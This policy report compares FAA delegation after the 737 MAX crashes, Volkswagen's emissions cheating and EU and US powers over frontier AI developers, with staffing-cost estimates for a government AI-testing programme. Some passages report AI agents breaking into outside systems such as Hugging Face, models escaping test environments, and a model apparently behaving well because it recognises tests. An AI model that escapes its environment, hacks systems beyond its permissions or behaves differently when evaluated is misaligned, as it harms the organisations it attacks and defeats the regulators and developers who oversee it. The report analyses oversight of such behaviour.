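The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to judge whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The panel also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

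Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. Boeing also never assessed MCAS in its documents "as a complete and integrated function", according to the panel, quoted by Reuters. An official could therefore read one part of the file, find nothing wrong, and still not understand what the whole system could do. Poor communication between FAA offices made this worse.

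The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old models, according to AVweb. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. Neither had classed it as safety-critical, a designation that would have brought closer scrutiny.

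The FAA therefore relied on Boeing both to do the work and to identify which parts of it needed further review. Boeing's 2013 plan to describe MCAS as an extension of an older system made further review of MCAS less likely.

The investigators disagree about how deep the problem went. The House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the industry's interests. It describes two other safety disputes, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Two fatal crashes and months of criticism may have influenced their answers, but the disputes suggest that hiring more specialists would not have been enough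 unless managers were also willing to back them.

The FAA was outnumbered. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. That is at least 100 Boeing engineers for each FAA certification engineer. The FAA has historically assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to Boeing, which makes the ratio at least 400 to one. But most Boeing engineers are not delegates, so the FAA had to supervise the decisions of far fewer people.

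### The case for delegation

Two weeks after the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades". Without it, he said, the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). That is about $180,000 per employee. He also said that European regulators delegate even more, according to Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019).

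The FAA's safety record is a serious argument for delegation. Even the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* describes the record as historically excellent. Pilots, airlines and accident investigators share the credit, so the record cannot prove that delegation works well. But if delegation were inherently dangerous, decades of heavy use should have produced many more badly designed aircraft.

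Elwell's estimate is less helpful because it compares the existing system with one that delegates nothing. A regulator could also delegate the work and repeat some of it. If repeating a finding took as much effort as making it, the FAA could repeat 5% of the delegated work with about 500 people and $90 million a year at Elwell's rates.

If the FAA chose that 5% at random, it would have a 95% chance of missing any particular finding, such as one about MCAS. To do better, it would have to pick the newest and most dangerous features, which takes people who understand the design well enough to recognise them. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of delegation was not based on risk.

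### What changed after the crashes

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and it did not return to service until November 2020. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act without a command from the pilot, and it gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate. Both changes address weaknesses that the MCAS investigations exposed.

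Two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's delegates and was struggling with limited engineering resources (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021). It was unclear whether the agency could identify the next serious danger in the delegated work. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

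The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing's delegates, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which stalled the plan.

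The FAA was more careful the next time. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency found that both were reporting comparable production quality, so it let Boeing issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates again from 20 July 2026.

Because the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks, the FAA could compare its own results with Boeing's. The comparison would be more convincing if the FAA (2026) had published the numbers in its announcement, and if Boeing had not known which weeks were its own. It also covered only whether finished aircraft matched their approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so even a perfect inspection of every new 737 MAX would not have removed the danger.

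### How AI developers assess themselves

AI developers do more of their own certification than Boeing did. Each large developer writes a safety policy with thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI runs or commissions the tests, and its leaders decide whether a model has reached a level and which safeguards it needs. Outside testers such as AISI may contribute evidence, but they do not make these decisions.

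| | Aircraft under the FAA | Frontier AI models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The FAA | The developer |
| Who does most of the testing | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Who declares the result | The FAA, or company delegates acting for it | The developer |
| Federal approval before release | Required | Not required |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

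- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that confirms these controls are working
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it is not a new law and does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the document fits on one page and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

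The external auditor could still be an improvement. If Boeing had hired one with full access in 2016, the auditor might have found the delegates' unanswered questions about MCAS. But under the accord the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

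### Where the comparison holds

In both aviation and AI, the people who understand the product best work for the company and may see a danger long before any official does, but they also work to a schedule. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and AI developers are in at least as much of a hurry to release their models.

Late changes are another shared risk. After testing a model, an AI developer may train it further, or give it new tools and more computing power. The test results then describe a weaker system than the current one, just as the FAA's understanding of MCAS was based on a weaker version after March 2016.

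The comparison fails because a Boeing delegate checks a design against a rule that the FAA wrote and that other engineers can apply, while no regulator has written an equivalent rule for frontier models, with agreed tests and a passing score. A government that simply authorised developers to certify their own models would be letting them decide what counts as safe as well as check whether their models meet that standard.

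An AI developer's evaluators have no legal duty to represent the public. Boeing's delegates had one and often failed to act on it. A similar duty would therefore not be enough for AI, but it would give a worried employee a reason to call the regulator. Aviation rules also rest on decades of accident investigations, whereas nobody yet knows how well most AI tests predict real-world harm.

### Rechecking a developer's work

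A regulator that delegates work needs to be able to recheck it, as the 737 MAX showed. The FAA had the legal authority to examine MCAS, but too few of its staff understood the system well enough to know that they should. AISI has staff who can repeat a developer's tests, but it cannot make the developer give them the model.

An AI regulator could leave most tests to the developer and choose a few important results to check. Its staff would need the same version of the model, the original transcripts and their own method of elicitation, since reusing the developer's method could repeat its mistakes. They would also need to hear about any later change that might affect the results. A small team could do this for each major model, but it would still need someone skilled at elicitation, because delegation reduces the number of experts a government needs much more than it reduces the skill they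 must have.

The regulator could also borrow the idea behind the FAA's alternating weeks. Both it and the developer would run the same test on the same model without seeing each other's scores. If the developer's score for a dangerous ability was repeatedly lower than the regulator's, the regulator would have grounds to examine how the developer tests and to take over more of the work.

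## Legal powers to demand information and access: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Most of the testing bodies described so far can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A law can instead require developers to hand over documents, incident reports or the model itself. The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind, enforceable since 2 August 2026, and California and New York have passed narrower laws. Such laws also seem to reduce the need for scarce experts, because officials who can make a developer explain its model may have less to work out for themselves.

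### What the European Commission can demand

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to offer access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. AISI, which has no legal power over developers, had already tested Mythos.

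The AI Act now gives the Commission a series of steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as an escalating sequence:

1. Developers of general-purpose models prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents.
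2. The Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
3. If the answers are not good enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model.
4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, including one that ignores a request at an earlier step.

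The European Commission can request information from an AI developer with few formalities. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The developer's lawyers can write the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is incomplete or misleading. The EU's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request on the panel's behalf.

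*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission access a model for evaluation through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging that would record the tests. AISI asked developers for a similar assurance about logging in 2024, but had no power to require it.

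The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a public contract. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has worked under contract for a developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically exclude anyone, but a strict reading would shrink the pool of experts, because many people who have tested unreleased models did so under contract to the companies that built them.

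The fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for developers that ignore information requests or refuse access, but the text of the law (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*) applies the 3% limit to both.

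The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In an urgent case, if the Commission finds at first sight that a developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

### Who reads the answers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before these powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament and said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That implies at least 20 or so technical people, though she gave no exact number.

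Journalists' counts are slightly lower. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gives 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is expanding by "an additional 38 people", but this may refer to the existing unit rather than new recruits because the figure is so close to the other counts.

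By any of these figures, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical team, and it also has to do legal and policy work. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the job will probably take more than 150 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

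Recruitment has been slow, which Dagens PS attributes largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who previously worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. tportal notes that he has no direct experience of AI safety. The office has also borrowed an academic, as AISI did. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose subjects include model testing, as lead scientific adviser.

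### The first requests, and what followed

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, and 29 August was the Saturday of the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

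One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, external evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The number of recipients is therefore a poor measure of how much safety information the office has to read. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

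The office called each letter a "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion. Mondaq explains that nobody has to answer a simple request about an AI system, though the Commission can fine a company that answers falsely. Requests about the models inside those systems fall under Article 91, under which the developer "shall supply the information requested".

In October the requests became linked to the summer's incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin (2026), summarising Euronews reporting in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that both had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot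 escape.

The case has exposed a gap in the Act, which exempts research and testing. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts models under test outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during testing, when the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

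In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go further and use evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

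### California, New York and the federal rule that lapsed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Most disclosure rules cover only released models.

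New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to receive the reports.

The earlier federal reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protection of model weights and red-teaming results. In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed a detailed rule that would have required quarterly reports and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

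| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | 2023 federal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The Commerce Department |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
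| Power to demand the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff to read the information | About 40 in the safety unit | No dedicated evaluators under the law | The new office, which developers pay for | Export-control officials, with the AI testing centre in the same department |

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the information from developers, is better suited to emergencies than to technical disputes. It coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, so it knows how to take an urgent call and pass it on. Judging whether a developer has underestimated the risk from a model it uses internally requires different skills. New York's financial regulator has experience examining companies and charging them for it, but both agencies will have to find people who understand frontier models.

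The American definitions are also narrow. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt, and the agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

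### Can disclosure replace expertise?

The argument for relying on disclosure is that developers already know more about their models than any government does, a law can make them share that knowledge, and reading a test result costs less than producing one. On this view, a government could hire lawyers and a few technical readers and leave the testing to the companies.

Developers generally know more than governments about their models, but they sometimes miss important facts, and a government that only collects what developers know will miss them too. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in April 2026, and Anthropic found out only in July. If the Commission had asked in May for a list of incidents, Anthropic could have answered honestly and left these out. AISI has also found vulnerabilities that developers then listed in their safety documents.

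A request may also never reach the people who know the answer. Boeing's delegates knew about the dangers of MCAS, but the people who dealt with the FAA did not pass that information on. Article 91 lets lawyers reply for a developer, but they can give a complete answer only if the right engineers have talked to them.

The law can make developers share what officials ask for, so officials have to know what to ask. The AI Office has chosen its questions reasonably well. Mätzler writes that the requests were less simple than their title and that the office had "done its homework", though his firm may gain business if the requests look demanding. The question about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor is a good one because it concerns a developing problem, not just issues that were in the news last summer.

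Spotting what an answer leaves out is harder. METR's investigators noticed gaps in the first transcripts that OpenAI gave them after the Hugging Face attack. Someone with less experience of AI agents might have thought the transcripts were complete.

Even a simple figure can take some expertise to check. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments. A common approximation is to multiply the two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. The developer also says it used 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at 40% of that, the chips would have done about 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than three times as many.

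The developer may have a good explanation, such as restarting a failed run or using the extra computing power for a later stage of training. It might also have trained a second model that it did not mention. An official with a spreadsheet can find the discrepancy, but someone who has trained large models will have a much better idea of which explanation is plausible.

Reading a developer's safety report costs less than running tests. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical post, and 220 working days a year, one person costs about $1,600 a day, so two people could spend a full working week on a report for about $16,000. By comparison, METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing. A careful reader can learn what the developer did and whether its conclusions follow from its results, but somebody has to repeat at least a few of the tests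 to learn whether the results are right.

### Volkswagen: cars that passed every official test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when a company lies and regulators rely on its paperwork and a standard test. American law already required carmakers to describe any software that changed how a car's emission controls worked. Volkswagen did not disclose software that recognised an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during a test but largely did not on the road.

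The discovery began with a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, which hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013. The engineers carried portable equipment in the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta produced 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. Both Volkswagens passed emissions tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

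The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating until September 2015. In between, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions and recalled cars for a software fix. California's engineers tested the repaired cars and found that the fix had done little. They kept asking questions, and eventually they and the federal regulator refused to approve the next year's models. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

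Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite a legal duty to disclose and heavy penalties for false statements, and its software fooled the regulators' own laboratory. An unfamiliar test by university engineers first revealed the problem. A regulator was then able to expose the cheating because its engineers could tell that Volkswagen's explanations did not fit the measurements, and because it had the power to keep cars off the market. The university engineers knew how to measure exhaust and did not need to have worked at Volkswagen.

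A frontier model could produce the same pattern without any fraud by its developer. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. If a model does this, its developer could report its scores truthfully and still mislead the regulator. A request for information under Article 91 would not reveal the problem, but an evaluation under Article 92 might, if it used unfamiliar tests and full transcripts.

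The comparison is imperfect because engineers could measure nitrogen oxides against a legal limit and agree on the results, while most of the dangers in a frontier model have no such limit. Developers therefore have more room to dispute an unwelcome result, which makes the regulator's own expertise more important.

### The Medicare portal

A developer can also give a government accurate information too late. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of the country's portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, so the government that most needed the information went without it during the delay. Punto Informatico lists Australian sites among those that AI agents attacked in 2026.

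None of the four sets of rules in the table would have fixed this, because each directs reports to its own government. A country without a disclosure law depends on the developer's goodwill or on another government passing on the information. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' attacks before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That suggests a legal duty makes a difference, although both companies knew the Commission was days away from gaining the power to fine them.

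A reporting deadline usually runs from when the company discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly can take a long time to report without breaking the rule. Governments can depend less on developers by monitoring their own systems. Ordinary security staff, whom most governments already employ, can do this, and it would work against attackers of every kind. But monitoring is not foolproof, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

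### What a few officials can do with reports and tip-offs

Supporters of disclosure can concede all this and still reasonably reply that a government doesn't have to read everything or repeat every test. It can wait for incident reports, protect employees who speak up and punish companies that lie, and none of this takes many experts.

Incident reports are the strongest point in the reply. An official can understand that an AI agent has broken into another company without any skill in elicitation. The early briefings in Brussels show that reports can arrive in time to be useful. One report can also lead to the discovery of other incidents, as happened when the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its old tests.

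Whistleblowers can tell a small team what a company's documents leave out. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, and a report through it could let an official send a precise request under Article 91 without having worked out the problem alone. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and requires large developers to set up an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But somebody still has to distinguish a serious warning from a mistaken one or a grudge, and many technical staff hold shares whose value a warning might reduce. Several people inside Volkswagen knew about the software for years, but outsiders found the problem.

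How well a fine deters false statements depends on the chance of detection. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expects the Commission to detect a false statement one time in 20, the expected fine is at most €30 million, compared with €300 million if the chance is one in two. More experts would raise the chance of detection, so large fines work best when the regulator also has technical staff. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which gives a company of that size little financial reason to be careful, although a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

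The reply is therefore convincing for events that have already happened and been noticed, but much weaker for a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm. No incident report will describe an ability that nobody has properly tested for, and an employee can't blow the whistle on something the company doesn't know about.

### Which tasks legal powers cover

Of the six tasks in a testing programme, these powers help most with negotiating access. AISI could do nothing when Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, but the Commission could set a deadline for access and fine a developer that missed it, at least for a model on the EU market. Hiring from developers does not give a government this power, because a former OpenAI employee has no more right to see an unreleased model than a professor does.

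Using the power takes expertise, however. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and lets it set minimum speeds. Officials who ask for too little will get a connection that complies with their request but is useless to them. If they ask for the weights, they will need somewhere secure to keep them or a safe way to work on the developer's machines. Journalists raised this security problem in May, when the Commission was only discussing access, and its spokesperson promised precautions without giving details.

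Legal powers also help with reading safety documents and investigating incidents, since officials get more material and can demand what is missing. They don't help with elicitation, the skill of getting a model's best performance. An evaluator who lacks that skill will still underestimate a model, even with access to its weights.

These powers cost little to run but are slow to obtain. The AI Act became law in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A government can recruit an experienced engineer from a developer in a fraction of that time, but the engineer may leave after two years, while a statutory duty remains until lawmakers repeal it. The 2023 US federal rule lasted less than 15 months because it rested on an executive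 order, which the next president could revoke on his first day.

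## A worked comparison: staffing one testing programme by each route

Suppose a government wants to test six frontier models a year for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and to brief ministers on the results. It plans for a team equivalent to 40 full-time staff. It could hire laterally, borrow academics, train career staff, use a national laboratory or contract with outside evaluators. The costs below use American prices and rest partly on assumptions, which are marked.

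### The programme

IFP expects a testing body to need one support post for every six to ten technical ones. This programme has 35 technical posts and five for management and ministerial briefings, a ratio of seven to one. The split of the 35 among the six tasks is an assumption:

- designing evaluations: 11
- elicitation: 7
- running tests securely: 7
- reading safety documents: 4
- negotiating model access: 2
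- investigating incidents: 4

Testing six models a year for three risks each takes 18 tests. If the seven elicitation specialists each work 220 days a year, they would have about 86 person-days per test (7 × 220 ÷ 18). That should be enough for several weeks of expert red-teaming, unless a few developers finish their models at the same time.

Civil servants have to run the programme and answer to ministers under every route, so each route includes the same five management posts. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, these cost $1.75 million.

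Computing also costs the same on every route, so the totals below leave it out. If each model needs two sets of agent tests at $100,000 each, plus $10,000 of biology questions, computing for six models would cost $1.26 million. IFP's method, which adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads and takes 8% of the total, gives $1.23 million. The two estimates are close partly by luck.

### What a staff-year costs

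For lateral hiring, the low estimate is IFP's $350,000 a post. IFP multiplies the top General Schedule salary of $195,200 by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's budget, which leaves about $155,000 for overheads. The high estimate of $655,000 keeps the same overheads but assumes that the government matches the $500,000 median for software engineers at AI companies, which federal pay rules would not normally allow. The team would cost between $14.0 million (35 × $350,000 + $1.75 million) and $24.7 million.

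NSF's borrowed academics each cost about $36,000 a year more than its permanent staff. Adding that to IFP's rate gives $386,000, assuming the gap has not changed since the 2013 audit. If the academics also spend a fifth of their time on their own research, the government needs 44 of them to get 35 staff-years of work. The total cost therefore ranges from $15.3 million to $18.7 million. If universities or foundations paid all the salaries, the government's cost could fall to about $7.2 million.

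Career staff would be cheaper if many were junior. If the average salary were $130,000, two-thirds of the top rate, each person would cost $234,000 with overheads. The team would then cost $9.9 million a year, compared with $14.0 million if everyone earned the top rate. The government would also have to spend between $4.1 million and $6.1 million on six months' pay and overheads for 35 trainees before they did any useful work.

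National laboratories are harder to price, because their published accounts cover much more than AI specialists. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) gives operating costs of $3.45 billion and 9,340 employees, or about $369,000 each. Sandia National Laboratories' *Facts & Figures* (2026) gives an operating budget of $5.6 billion, or $343,000 for each of the 16,320 full-time equivalents employed there at the end of September 2025. Sandia's internal labour cost nearly $3 billion, according to the Albuquerque Journal, so it spent about 87 cents on everything else for every dollar of labour.

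These averages probably understate the price of a specialist. They count students and support staff, whose costs a laboratory recovers partly by charging more for its technical staff's time. The overhead charge also funds research that the laboratory chooses itself (Department of Energy, 2024). If we assume that three in five employees charge their time directly to projects, Livermore's average rises to about $616,000. That may be too high for AI testing, since Livermore's costs also include lasers and other expensive equipment. With Sandia's average as the low figure, the team would cost $13.8 million to $23.3 million.

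For contractors, the best public evidence comes from the Pentagon's federally funded research and development centres. GAO's *Defense Research Centers* lists what the department committed to each centre in 2021 and how many staff-years of technical work it got:

| Centre | Department's spending | Technical staff-years | Cost per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses (Systems and Analyses Center) | $174.7 million | 498 | $351,000 |
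| MITRE | $777.4 million | 2,042 | $381,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | $83.7 million | 203 | $412,000 |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | $726.5 million | 1,134 | $641,000 |

Lincoln Laboratory develops radar, lasers and spacecraft technology, so it is a better comparison for Livermore than for a team that tests software. If prices have risen by 20% since 2021, the cheapest centre in the table would now charge about $421,000 per staff-year. A commercial evaluator could charge about $720,000, assuming it pays the $500,000 median, has the same overheads as the government and adds a 10% profit. The contracted team would cost $16.5 million to $27.0 million.

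### The five routes compared

The costs are for a normal year with every post filled. The timings are assumptions based on how long hiring, training and contracting took in earlier cases. A test is useful if an official could responsibly give its result to a minister, even if the test covers only one of the three risks. A route is at full strength when it supplies all the work it can do well.

| Route | Annual cost, without computing | Months to first useful test | Months to full strength | Tasks it covers | Tasks it partly covers |
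|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral hiring | $14.0–24.7 million | 4–7 | 12–18 | Elicitation, secure testing, documents, incidents | Design, access |
| Academic assignments | $15.3–18.7 million | 4–7 | 12–24 | Design, documents | Access, incidents |
| Trained career staff | $9.9–14.0 million | 6–12 | 15–42 | Secure testing, documents, access | Design, elicitation, incidents |
| National laboratory | $13.8–23.3 million | 2–4 | 12–24 | Design of weapons tests, secure testing | Documents, incidents |
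| Contracted evaluators | $16.5–27.0 million | 1–2 with a standing contract, otherwise 6–12 | 6–18 | Design, elicitation | Secure testing, documents, incidents |

Most of the cost ranges overlap, so a government has little reason to choose among these routes on price alone. Career staff are the exception, but they take the longest to reach full strength because some need three years to learn to design evaluations. A British team would be cheaper on any of these routes. Forty posts would cost about $6.3 million at the Competition and Markets Authority's median pay and IFP's multiplier, though that median also covers lawyers and administrators.

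The estimates for lateral hiring and academics allow three to six months for recruitment and one month to set up tests with free software. AISI built its team quickly, but it had inherited a taskforce, so a new body would probably take longer. Recruiting many academics may also be slow. One expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times with plenty of notice.

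A laboratory can start quickly with weapons scientists who already have clearances, but would have to recruit and clear people who are good at elicitation. A government can start even faster with a contractor if the contract is already in place. LawAI suggests agreements that let an agency order work as needed, without fixing the amount in advance, but these take a long time to set up. An agency can skip full competition if it can show "unusual and compelling urgency".

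### If 35% of the team leaves each year

When someone leaves, the team loses work while the post is empty and while the replacement settles in. Assume this takes six months for a lateral hire and a year for career staff, who also need training. With 15% annual turnover among the 35 technical staff, the lateral team loses 2.6 staff-years of work a year (35 × 0.15 × 0.5) and the career team loses 5.3. With 35% turnover, the losses rise to 6.1 and 12.3. The career team would then do only about two-thirds of its planned technical work.

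The loss of experience is worse. If everyone is equally likely to leave and the team has existed for several years, 61% of the staff (0.85³), or about 21 people, will have served at least three years at 15% annual turnover. At 35% turnover the share falls to 27%, or fewer than ten people. The programme needs 11 designers, so at the higher rate a career team could not fill those posts if they all required three years' experience. If they required only one year, about 23 people would have enough experience.

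Annual turnover among academics on assignment cannot stay as low as 15% for long. Because assignments are limited to four years, at least a quarter of the team leaves in an average year, or half if nobody extends a two-year assignment.

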